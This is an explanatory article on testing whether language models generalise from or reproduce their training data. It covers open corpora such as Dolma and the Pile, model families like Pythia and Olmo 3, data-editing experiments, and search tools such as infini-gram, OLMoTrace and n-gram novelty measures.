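# Do language models generalise from their pretraining data or reproduce it? How to test this with open corpora

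## What it means to generalise from training data or to reproduce it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, called the training corpus, and people use it to continue a text, answer questions or write code. Some of its output appears word for word in the corpus, and some only follows what is frequent there. Models also generalise, which here means that they give correct or consistent answers in cases that the corpus does not contain, even in other words.

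For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can tell generalisation from reproduction with much confidence, because the training corpus is secret. An open corpus is a training dataset that anyone can download and search, published with the model trained on it. Researchers can use it to test by experiment whether the model generalises or reproduces.

Whether models generalise or reproduce matters for evaluation, law and prediction. A score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, measures ability only if the answers were not in the model's training data. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, argues that if outputs trace back to memorised data, privacy leaks and copyright problems may result from the way these models learn rather than being occasional accidents. Predicting what an AI system will do in a situation that nobody has written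 about also requires knowing what it carries over from situations that people have written about.

### Tokens, stages and checkpoints

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. A run of n consecutive tokens or words is an n-gram, so "a bat and a ball" is a 5-gram of words.

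Training proceeds in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a short stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. In post-training, the developers train the model on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to practice prompts. Throughout training, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which researchers can test later.

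The training stages are not fully separate. The Olmo team put instructions and worked-out reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. A base model that behaves somewhat like an assistant may have learned to do so during midtraining.

### What the training objective rewards

In pretraining the developers adjust the model so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy loss. Write p(x) for the probability of a text x in the distribution of the training data and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. Then

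L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard way to split this quantity in two:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the data are, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the number of extra bits needed to encode the data using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So every reduction in the loss moves the model's distribution closer to that of the data.

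The loss formula has no term for whether a text is true. In a puzzle from Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (2005), a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball, which is five cents. The tempting answer, ten cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains this puzzle 100 times, followed 60 times by $0.10 and 40 times by $0.05. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the answer. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 has an average loss of 2.05 bits. Pretraining therefore favours the first model, even though it is wrong more often.

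Counting of this kind works only where the same context recurs, and most long contexts occur once in a corpus or not at all. Pham observes that the training objective doesn't determine what a model should do in those cases, and that a model which reproduced its training set perfectly would in a narrow sense have solved its problem. Kalai and colleagues hold that a model which only regurgitates training texts fails at the basic task of language modelling. Both statements can be true, because p can stand for two things. If p is the finite list of documents in the corpus, a model that copies them perfectly is optimal, but if p is the wider population of text from which the corpus is a sample, the same model gives any new document a probability of zero, and its loss is infinite. Developers train on the finite list and hope the model will do well on the wider population. The remaining question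 is which parts of the data a given model follows, and how far beyond them it goes.

### Four explanations for one answer

Suppose that a model answers the puzzle with $0.05.

A model that solves the bat-and-ball puzzle may be reproducing a passage from its training data. The puzzle is famous, and a corpus of trillions of tokens very probably holds many copies of it with the solution attached. A long n-gram shared by the model's output and a document, including the explanation, would be evidence of copying. So would failure when the question differs from the document. For example, if the pair costs $2.30 and the bat costs $2.00 more than the ball, the ball costs $0.15, but a model that can only recite would still answer $0.05, or something senseless.

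A model can learn to pair a question with an answer because they often occur together, without copying any particular passage. The words "bat", "ball" and "$1.10" may occur near "$0.05" more often than near other small sums. In that case the model's explanation could be newly worded, but its confidence in the answer should rise and fall with how often the words and the answer occur together in the corpus. It should also give the same answer to a different question in the same words. One way to check is to change the question so that the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball. If the two still cost $1.10 together, the intuitive answer of ten cents is correct, and a model that answers five cents is responding to the familiar wording.

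A model that has learned a method for solving the puzzle should be able to apply it to other prices and objects. If the total is t and the difference is d, the ball costs (t − d)/2, which is $0.15 for the new prices. An answer of $0.15 is good evidence that the model has learned a method, but not proof. The corpus might contain a worksheet with exactly these prices, which researchers can search for if the corpus is open. It might also contain hundreds of reworded versions of the puzzle, from which a model could learn only the narrow recipe "subtract, then halve". Harder variants, with three objects or a ratio instead of a difference, show how general the model's method is.

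A wrong answer can also be informative. A model that answers $0.30 for the new prices has computed t − d. It cannot have taken that number from the original puzzle, so it is consistently applying a rule, but the wrong one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its variants from these same two formulas. It labels t − d the answer of a parrot and (t − d)/2 the answer of an intelligence, and finds that checkpoints of the larger Olmo 3 model switch between the two. The labels are convenient, but a model also has to do arithmetic on new numbers to give the parrot's answer.

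The remaining explanation, post-training, concerns when the model acquired the answer more than how. If the base model answers $0.10 and the post-trained version answers $0.05, that would be evidence for it. But the post-training data may contain the puzzle or many similar sums, so the same three possibilities apply to that smaller dataset. Post-training can also be wrongly credited with teaching something the model had already learned. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if a benchmark goes unnoticed in undisclosed midtraining data, reinforcement learning with spurious rewards can work as well as with true ones.

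Before researchers could search the training data, they changed the numbers in the puzzles they gave to models. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3 because the researchers could not know whether the original puzzles were in its training set. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) also changed the objects, to a rice cooker and a food processor that cost $200 together. Verbatim copying is an unlikely explanation for a model's answers to such variants, but only a search of the corpus can show how many similar puzzles the model was trained on.

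### Wording, frequencies and dispositions

A model can reproduce its data at different levels, and a test that works at one level can miss the others entirely.

Verbatim reproduction, where the output matches a training passage word for word, is the easiest kind to recognise and matters most for copyright. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) reports that long exact copies are fairly uncommon when a model translates or reasons, especially where the answer is short. Verbatim reproduction is therefore of limited use in explaining how models do these tasks. A short answer such as "$0.05" almost certainly occurs in any large corpus, so finding it there is not evidence that the model copied it.

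They therefore propose a looser notion, distributional memorisation, which is agreement in rank order between a model's output probabilities and frequencies in its training data. A model shows it if it generally assigns higher probability to the answers that the corpus pairs more often with the question. It can do this without copying a sentence.

Dispositions are stable tendencies in what a model does or favours, such as a political stance or a readiness to deceive. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the stances in training documents with those that models expressed on eight policy issues, and found a correlation of 0.88. The test statements came from European voting-advice websites. One of them concerns free childcare for at least three days a week, and a model can take a side on it even if no training document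 discusses that proposal. Such a case is hard to classify as reproducing or generalising, because the leaning matches the data but the application may be new. Similarly, a model might learn from thousands of worked solutions to write out the equations before it answers, and that habit would help with a puzzle that nobody has published. A filter for long verbatim matches would not detect the habit or the political leaning.

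### Rules and exceptions in one model

A model can both memorise and generalise. Learning English past tenses takes both, because "jumped" follows a rule but "went" has to be remembered. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this combination in a problem that can be solved mathematically. Each training example is a random list of numbers with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a fixed rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. With probability ε, a coin flip determines the label, which makes it an isolated fact. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. The model is tested on how well it applies the rule to new examples and how well it reproduces the coin-flip labels from training.

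With enough spare capacity, a single network can both learn the rule and recall the facts. However, regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, can help it learn the rule while making its recall of the facts worse. The setting is far simpler than a language model, so the result shows only that it is possible for one network to do both.

Experiments on language models also suggest that memorising and generalising can go together. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised wrong answers in their training data, and traced their circuits, the parts of the network that carry out a given computation. The circuits for generalising appeared to be subsets of those for memorising. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first learned facts by rote, some of them attached to an artificial token. After further training on 50 of the memorised facts per relation,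 they could generalise across the memorised material. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) goes further and concludes that a model cannot learn a language well without memorising some of its training strings. In its experiments on artificial languages with known grammars, models had usually memorised some training strings by the time they performed best on new ones.

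Some questions can only be answered correctly from memory. A stranger's birthday, for example, cannot be worked out from a rule, so better generalisation would not help a model get it right. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the pretraining data occur there exactly once, we should expect a base model to invent at least 20 percent of the birthdays it gives.

The question of whether a model generalises from its training data or reproduces it makes sense for a particular behaviour on a particular set of cases, but hardly at all for the model as a whole. A model may have memorised the solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle and also be able to work it out. Its answer to the original puzzle can't show this, because both methods give five cents.

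### A match, a correlation, a change

A match, where the corpus contains the text or something close to it, is the weakest evidence that training data lie behind an answer. It shows only that the model could have copied. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of counting from 1 to 1000, which many models can probably do without having trained on that exact sequence. Looser searches can also return false matches, since a document can mention both Paris and France without stating that Paris is the capital. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because a search for "bat" and "ball" will miss the same puzzle told about a racket and a shuttlecock.

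A correlation across many questions is less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't establish the cause. Wang and colleagues found that models generally do better on test items whose phrases are more frequent in the corpus. They note that the models may have memorised more, or that more relevant text may have taught them to generalise better. The political result has a different weakness, because Ceron and colleagues found much the same stances in separate pretraining corpora. A model's stances would therefore probably correlate well even with those in a corpus it was not trained on.

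The strongest evidence comes from editing the training data and measuring how the model changes. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for doing this. A researcher chooses test questions, finds the documents in one stretch of the training data that seem relevant to them, and edits those documents. The researcher then resumes training from the checkpoint just before that stretch, using the edited data, and compares the result with the original model. Any measurable difference in behaviour is a causal effect of the edit. The effect may be partial, and the edited property may not be the only cause of the behaviour.

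Applied to the puzzle, this procedure could separate explanations that the model's outputs alone cannot distinguish. Suppose one removes every known copy of the puzzle and retrains the model. If it becomes less sure of $0.05 but still gets $0.15 on the new prices, the copies supported the familiar answer and the method came from elsewhere. If it does worse on both, the copies were helping to teach the method. If neither answer changes, other documents may have been enough, the search may have missed some versions, or the model may have learned the answer before the checkpoint from which retraining began. Missing relevant documents is a real risk. In case studies on factual knowledge and gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues found that existing ways to identify such documents do not fully account for what a model can do. The procedure also requires saved checkpoints, the internal state of the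 training algorithm at each of them, and the data in their original order, and few developers publish all of that.

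## Choosing a model whose training data can be inspected

Meta, Google and DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a researcher who has them can run the model and see the probability it assigns to any answer. But the companies keep the training text secret, and as Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens to Agents*, open weights do not imply open data. A researcher needs an open corpus to count the copies of the bat-and-ball puzzle in a model's training data, and some tests need more than the corpus.

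### What each test needs

Searching for a passage, or counting how often two names occur together, requires the exact corpus. Without it, researchers can only guess from the model's probabilities whether it trained on a text, a task called membership inference. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for this on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, using training texts and closely matched texts from outside the training data. The best methods had an average AUC (the chance of ranking a random training text above a random outside one) of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. That is too low to settle whether a model trained on any particular text.

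Before-and-after comparisons also require knowing the order in which documents appeared in training. If a document appeared at step 80,000, a researcher can compare checkpoints from before and after that step. The data-editing procedure of Nadkarni and colleagues is impossible without this order too.

Without intermediate checkpoints, researchers cannot tell when a model picked up a behaviour, and any retraining has to start from the beginning.

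Post-training data matters when the model under test is an assistant. A researcher who has only the pretraining corpus may mistake an answer learned from a post-training example for generalisation. Testing the base model avoids this problem, but some developers don't release one, and Ettinger and colleagues give Qwen 3 32B as an example.

Training code lets a researcher retrain the model while changing only the data. Someone who rebuilds the procedure from a written description will probably get some settings wrong, and any of those errors could explain why the new model behaves differently.

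The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) calls a model "fully open" if its weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, code, documentation and all its data are public (Heineman, 2026, *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*).

### Model families with open corpora

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models in 2023. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they were all trained on the same data in the same order. EleutherAI trained one set on the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code, and another on a copy of the Pile with duplicates removed. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports training on about 300 billion tokens, which is just under one pass through the Pile or about one and a half through the deduplicated copy. Comparing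 the two sets is an easy way to study the effects of repetition, although the partial second pass through the deduplicated copy reintroduces some. Pythia's main weakness is its limited ability. The largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, so it has little reasoning to test.

Ai2's first OLMo models came with Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens. About 85 percent of it is from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Shi and colleagues note that this release had no midtraining stage and included post-training only for the 7-billion-parameter model. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 cover pretraining, midtraining and post-training. Olmo 3 was pretrained on Dolma 3, midtrained on Dolmino and post-trained on Dolci.

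The mix is the right version of Dolma 3 to search. It contains the 5.9 trillion tokens on which Ai2 trained the model, while the pool contains the nine trillion that Ai2 collected and cleaned. To make the mix, the team dropped a large part of the web pages and repeated some of the best material. A search of the pool would therefore return web pages that the model was not trained on. It would also undercount the repeated pages. FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages, has 34 billion tokens in the pool and 152 billion in the mix, so counting in the pool would understate the frequency of its pages more than fourfold. However, Ettinger and colleagues describe the published mix as a reconstruction of the data sampled during training.

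Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities, has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, so it is the natural choice for questions about languages other than English. It is a poor choice for studying verbatim copying, because the developers left some tokens out of the loss during pretraining to stop the model from memorising passages.

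| Family | Parameters | Pretraining text | Stages with published data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | The Pile, about 300B tokens read | Pretraining (the only stage) |
| OLMo 1 | 1B, 7B | Dolma, 3T tokens | Pretraining; post-training for 7B |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | Web pages, code, papers, mathematics | Pretraining, midtraining, post-training |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Dolma 3 Mix, 5.9T tokens | Pretraining, midtraining, post-training |
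| Apertus | 8B, 70B | About 15T tokens, many languages | Pretraining, post-training |
| Olmicro | 275M to 2.7B | 423B to 5.07T tokens | Pretraining, midtraining |

The developers of all six families also published intermediate checkpoints.

Other options include Marin, from Stanford, and K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, both of which Ettinger and colleagues count as fully open. Another is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its first Falcon models mainly on RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus of about five trillion tokens, but released only about 600 billion of them. A passage missing from the public part may well be in the rest.

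Ai2 added to the list in 2026. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on six trillion tokens. On 30 November, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five small base models as a modern successor to Pythia, with 1,707 checkpoints. The *Olmicro* collection also includes the full training state, so researchers can resume training from a checkpoint. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs, making retraining experiments feasible for a university group. Many of the layers in both releases, including 80 percent of those in Olmicro, are recurrent. They carry a running summary of the text instead of accessing every earlier token directly, so findings about how these models store text may not hold for ordinary transformers. A larger release may be coming, since *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training code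 as part of the system behind the next generation of Olmo.

The model also has to be good enough at the task. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, Ettinger and colleagues report scores of 78.1 percent for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and 0.1 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus assistant, which doesn't have Olmo's training in long reasoning. Apertus solves too few of these problems for researchers to test whether it recalls the solutions or works them out.

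### What closed models can and cannot support

Most people use closed models, and many researchers study them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that studying closed models is usually a mistake when the aim is to learn something general about a model, and gives three reasons.

Companies update their language models, sometimes without notice, and withdraw old versions, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. On a test of recognising prime numbers, results from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 percent.

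It is also unclear which part of a chat service produced the answer, since the service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model. If the service answers $0.15 to the altered bat-and-ball puzzle, the arithmetic may have happened outside the model.

The last reason is that closed models return little besides text. Suppose someone forgets to bring a pillow on a camping trip and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. A model with knowledge of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the stuffing, even if neither is its first choice. To test this, researchers need the probabilities of words they choose themselves, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that provides them.

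With open weights, a researcher can keep a fixed copy of the model, run it without the surrounding product and read every probability. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models, but work on how training data affects behaviour often also needs some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients. They add that repeating a training run with different random seeds allows stronger conclusions, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

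They turn the argument into a checklist for papers, with three questions:

1. Do any of the main claims depend on a model's behaviour holding beyond the particular runs in the paper? If not, the other two questions don't apply.
2. Is the system clearly identified, known to be stable, and available for others to check? For an open-weight model this means at least a link and a download date.
3. Does the paper give enough information about the model to support the claim? For a benchmark score, the text of the answers may be enough. For an explanation of why a model behaves as it does, the authors need to know enough about its design, including its training data, to rule out other causes.

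A claim that a model generalises is an explanation of this last kind, so the third question will be hard to answer for a paper that makes this claim about a model with a secret corpus.

Closed models are still useful for showing that something is possible. If one proves a theorem that nobody had proved, others can check the proof without knowing anything about the model. The model can't have copied the whole proof, although without the corpus nobody can tell how close the nearest published argument was. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models as a rough upper baseline. They accept them too for research on how people use AI systems or on the harm those systems do, because that research should study the products people actually use.

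The most capable models are closed, but Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose one, since the comparisons behind it suffer from the same problems. This seems right when the goal is to explain a model's behaviour. It is less convincing for abilities that no open model has, because an imperfect study of a closed model is then the only kind possible.

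### Searching everything or taking a sample

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) reports how long it takes to search Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus. Looking up 100 names with an ordinary text search took 20 hours on 64 processors, and a prebuilt index cut this to 20 minutes.

A random sample takes fewer computing resources. The usual method for a corpus too large to hold in memory is reservoir sampling, which reads the documents once, in order, and keeps k of them. The first k documents go straight into the sample. After that, document number i enters with probability k/i and replaces one of the k at random. Each of the N documents has the same probability, k/N, of being in the final sample, and the method doesn't require knowing N in advance.

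Samples are good for estimating proportions. If 2 percent of a corpus is about politics, a random sample of 10,000 documents will nearly always give a figure between 1.7 and 2.3 percent, however large the corpus is. They are bad for finding rare text. If a passage occurs in m documents and the sample holds a fraction f of the corpus, the chance that the sample contains it at least once is about

1 − (1 − f)^m.

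Ai2 publishes a smaller mix of Dolma 3 for experiments, with about 2.7 percent of the documents. If this mix is treated as a random sample, it has a 76 percent chance of missing a passage that occurs in ten documents of the full corpus. A passage would have to occur in about 110 documents to have a 95 percent chance of appearing in the sample. A sample is therefore enough to show which way the political documents in a corpus lean, but researchers have to search the full corpus to find out whether a puzzle was in the training data.

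A search can also miss an exact copy if the index and the query use different tokenisers. Models split text differently, so a run of 13 tokens for one model may be 9 or 15 for another. Researchers should use the same tokeniser for both, or count in words. Per-token probabilities also aren't comparable between models that split text differently. The Olmo team instead uses bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A model that gives "$0.05" a probability of one quarter scores 2 bits over 5 bytes, or 0.4 bits per byte, however it splits the answer.

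### Overlapping corpora and stand-ins

It often helps to have a second model that did not train on the text in question. If both models can complete a passage and only one of them had it in its corpus, the passage may be easy to guess. This test only works if the second corpus lacks the text, and corpora with different names can share text. Most of Dolma and most of Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl. The code and mathematics in Dolma 3 draw on collections that SmolLM2's developers assembled, and its arXiv papers came through two earlier open corpora.

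Checking each test item against both corpora is therefore safer than looking for two corpora with nothing in common. Shi and colleagues did something similar to find texts that OLMo 2 had not trained on. They split each candidate into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and rejected it if 20 percent or more of those runs occurred anywhere in the training data. None of the candidate arXiv papers passed.

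When a model's corpus is secret, researchers sometimes search another one in its place. A study by He and colleagues did this to test how models judge facts that can be stated in either direction. They counted names in Dolma and asked models, for example, whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and whether Raul has a sibling named Diego. For marriages between a very frequent name and a rare one, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 accepted 71 percent of the facts when the frequent name came first and 45 percent when the rare name came first. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 also accepted more facts with the frequent name first, although nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows how much their training data overlap with Dolma.

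He and colleagues treat Dolma as the training data of the OLMo models. But Dolma was used for the first generation, and Shi and colleagues list a different mixture for OLMo 2, with web pages from a collection called DCLM-Baseline. Dolma was therefore a stand-in for the training data of all the models in the study. This probably had little effect on the results, since the frequent names occurred at least 100,000 times and the rarest group at most 1,000 times, and a gap that wide should also appear in other corpora. The results for Llama and Qwen therefore reveal little about what those models trained on, because almost any large collection of English text will mention Diego Maradona far more often than his brother.

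Stand-in corpora are much riskier for checking particular passages. A passage may be in the stand-in but not in the real corpus, which makes it look as if the model could have copied it when it couldn't have. With recent models, it is probably more common for a passage to be in the real corpus but missing from the stand-in, because the real corpora are so large. *Olmo Hybrid* gives 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen 3. Even if Qwen 3 had trained on every token of Dolma 3 Mix, those tokens would make up only about a sixth of its data, and a passage found only in the rest would look like the model's own work.

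## Checking how much of a model's text occurs word for word in its corpus

The most direct way to look for reproduction is to search the corpus for the model's text. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, this requires a prebuilt index. Researchers also need to compare the results with new human writing, because it too contains many phrases that other people have already used.

### Making trillions of tokens searchable

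Infini-gram, a search engine for text corpora, uses a data structure called a suffix array. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the string "aabaca". A suffix is the part of a string from some position to the end. In alphabetical order, the six suffixes of "aabaca" are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The suffix array lists their starting positions in that order, which are 5, 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4, counting from zero. Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, so to count "a", the program only has to find the first and last suffixes that begin with "a". This gives four occurrences. The same search for "ab" gives one.

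Because the list is sorted, the program can check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeat. Searching a trillion entries this way takes about 40 steps. A real index sorts tokens instead of letters and uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. Indexing RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one machine with 128 processors.

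Infini-gram counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase is, and finds the documents that contain it. For example, "University of Washington", the sample query in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama. The engine can also find the longest run of tokens immediately before a given word that occurs in the corpus. The ∞-gram language model uses this run to predict the next word from counts alone. Infini-gram matches only exact sequences, so a search for "a bat and a ball" will miss "a ball and a bat".

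What's In My Big Data (WIMBD), an earlier set of tools from Ai2, instead uses Elasticsearch for its search function (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, *What's In My Big Data?*, 2023). Elasticsearch keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. This suits searches for combinations of words, such as all documents that mention both "bat" and "$0.05", in any order. Elasticsearch can also store a normalised version of the text next to the exact one, so a search need not depend on formatting (*Getting Your Indices in a Row*, 2025).

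WIMBD's other function scans the whole corpus, dividing the counting among many processors. It is useful when there is no particular phrase to look up, such as when finding the most common 10-grams. A large corpus has too many different 10-grams to hold in memory, so WIMBD converts each to a short code. Occasionally two 10-grams share a code, and therefore a count.

Elazar and colleagues applied these tools to ten corpora. About half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. The most common 10-gram in the Pile was a dash repeated ten times, and ten question marks in a row occurred about nine million times in C4, a corpus of web pages. A long match between a model's text and its corpus can therefore be weak evidence of copying.

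Relying on an existing index can also lead researchers to search the wrong corpus. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used WIMBD's public index of Dolma to look for the pretraining data of OLMo 2 models, which were trained on a different mixture.

### From an answer to the documents behind it

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks an OLMo model's whole answer for text that occurs word for word in its pretraining, midtraining or post-training data. The tool searches infini-gram indexes of that data and displays the matching documents within a few seconds.

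It starts by splitting the answer into tokens and finding all maximal matching spans. These are runs of tokens that occur in the training data and are not part of a longer matching run. A span may not begin or end in the middle of a word, and it may contain a full stop or line break only at its end.

OLMoTrace finds the longest match from each position in an answer with a single lookup. Checking every possible span would be slow, since an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's test, has 105,111 of them. For each position, OLMoTrace takes the text from there to the end of the answer and finds where it would fall in the alphabetical list of the corpus's suffixes. The corpus almost never contains the whole text, but one of the two suffixes on either side of that place shares the longest possible beginning with it. OLMoTrace then drops any match that lies inside another.

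Most of the remaining spans are ordinary phrases. To find the more distinctive ones, OLMoTrace computes each span's unigram probability, which is the product of the frequencies of all its tokens in the corpus. For example, if each token in a six-token span makes up 1 percent of the corpus, the product is 10⁻¹². A span of three rare tokens, each with a frequency of one in a million, would have a product of 10⁻¹⁸ and so rank as more distinctive, despite being shorter. OLMoTrace keeps the spans with the lowest values, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length.

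For each of these, it retrieves up to ten passages from the training data, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans, and also passages from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a document higher the more words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt and the model's answer combined.

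The ranking is only moderately successful. When GPT-4o rated the results for 98 conversations, it judged 63 percent of the top documents to be on the right topic. In an earlier configuration, choosing spans by rarity rather than length raised this share from 57 to 64 percent.

In one of the team's examples, OLMo 2 correctly solved a counting problem from the 2024 AIME, and OLMoTrace found one line of its solution in the post-training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210. This equation is true and appears in solutions to many problems. The match shows that the model was trained on this calculation, but not whether it had to work out for itself that the problem called for it.

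### Two measures of novelty

To compare whole texts, researchers need a number. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. A text with N tokens has N − n + 1 n-grams, so

novelty(n) = (number of n-grams absent from the corpus) / (N − n + 1).

The non-novel suffix length at a position in the text is the length of the longest run of tokens that ends there and occurs in the corpus.

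*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) gives a small example in which every letter is a token. The corpus is "hello$world$", where the dollar sign marks the end of a document, and the text to check against it is "lloyd".

| n | n-grams in "lloyd" | Absent from the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
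| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

The suffix lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, with a mean of 1.4. They grow while the text matches "hello", fall to 0 at "y", which is not in the corpus, and return to 1 at "d", which occurs in "world".

An n-gram is novel exactly when the suffix length at its last token is less than n. For n = 3, the trigrams end at the third, fourth and fifth letters, where the suffix lengths are 3, 0 and 1. Two of these are below 3, so the proportion of novel trigrams is again 2/3. One pass through the text is therefore enough to calculate novelty for every n.

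### Comparing models with people

Novelty figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because new human writing also overlaps with the corpus. In the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues took human-written documents and removed all text that overlapped heavily with them from the Pile's training set. At half of the positions in these documents, the preceding six tokens still appeared as an exact sequence somewhere in the remaining 360 billion tokens. A six-token match between a model's answer and its corpus is therefore no sign of copying.

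RAVEN, an early test of novelty, already had such a baseline. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, trained three small models on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. They gave each model 1,000 passages of 512 words from the test set, which was not used for training, and had it continue each passage for 1,000 words. The baseline was the text that followed each passage in the test set.

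In the human text, 6 percent of the bigrams were novel, compared with 2 to 3 percent in the models' text. For trigrams, the figures were 31 percent and 17 to 22 percent. The models therefore reused short word combinations more than people did. For n above 6, however, their text was more novel than the human text, so they were not generally copying long passages. But GPT-2, a larger model also tested, sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

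McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the training data led models to copy from it. Wikitext-103 has 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, that share many sentences. All three small models produced the same 100-word passage, which occurs 56 times in the training set.

Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with a corpus thousands of times larger, testing the Pythia models against the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. Their search tool, Rusty-DAWG, stores the corpus as a network of overlapping strings instead of a sorted list (a suffix array). Its search time does not depend on the size of the corpus, but it needs about 29 bytes per token, compared with seven for a suffix array.

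The team first tried the Pile's validation set as the human baseline, but it was contaminated. A quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4 percent appeared there in full, up to the comparison's 1,000-token limit. Pythia would have seemed highly original against this baseline, so the team replaced it with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

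| Model | n | Novel in new human text | Novel in model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models trained on Wikitext-103 (words) | 2 | 6% | 2–3% |
| | 3 | 31% | 17–22% |
| Pythia 12B (tokens) | 2 | 5% | 8% |
| | 10 | 98% | 93% |
| | 100 | 100% | 99% |

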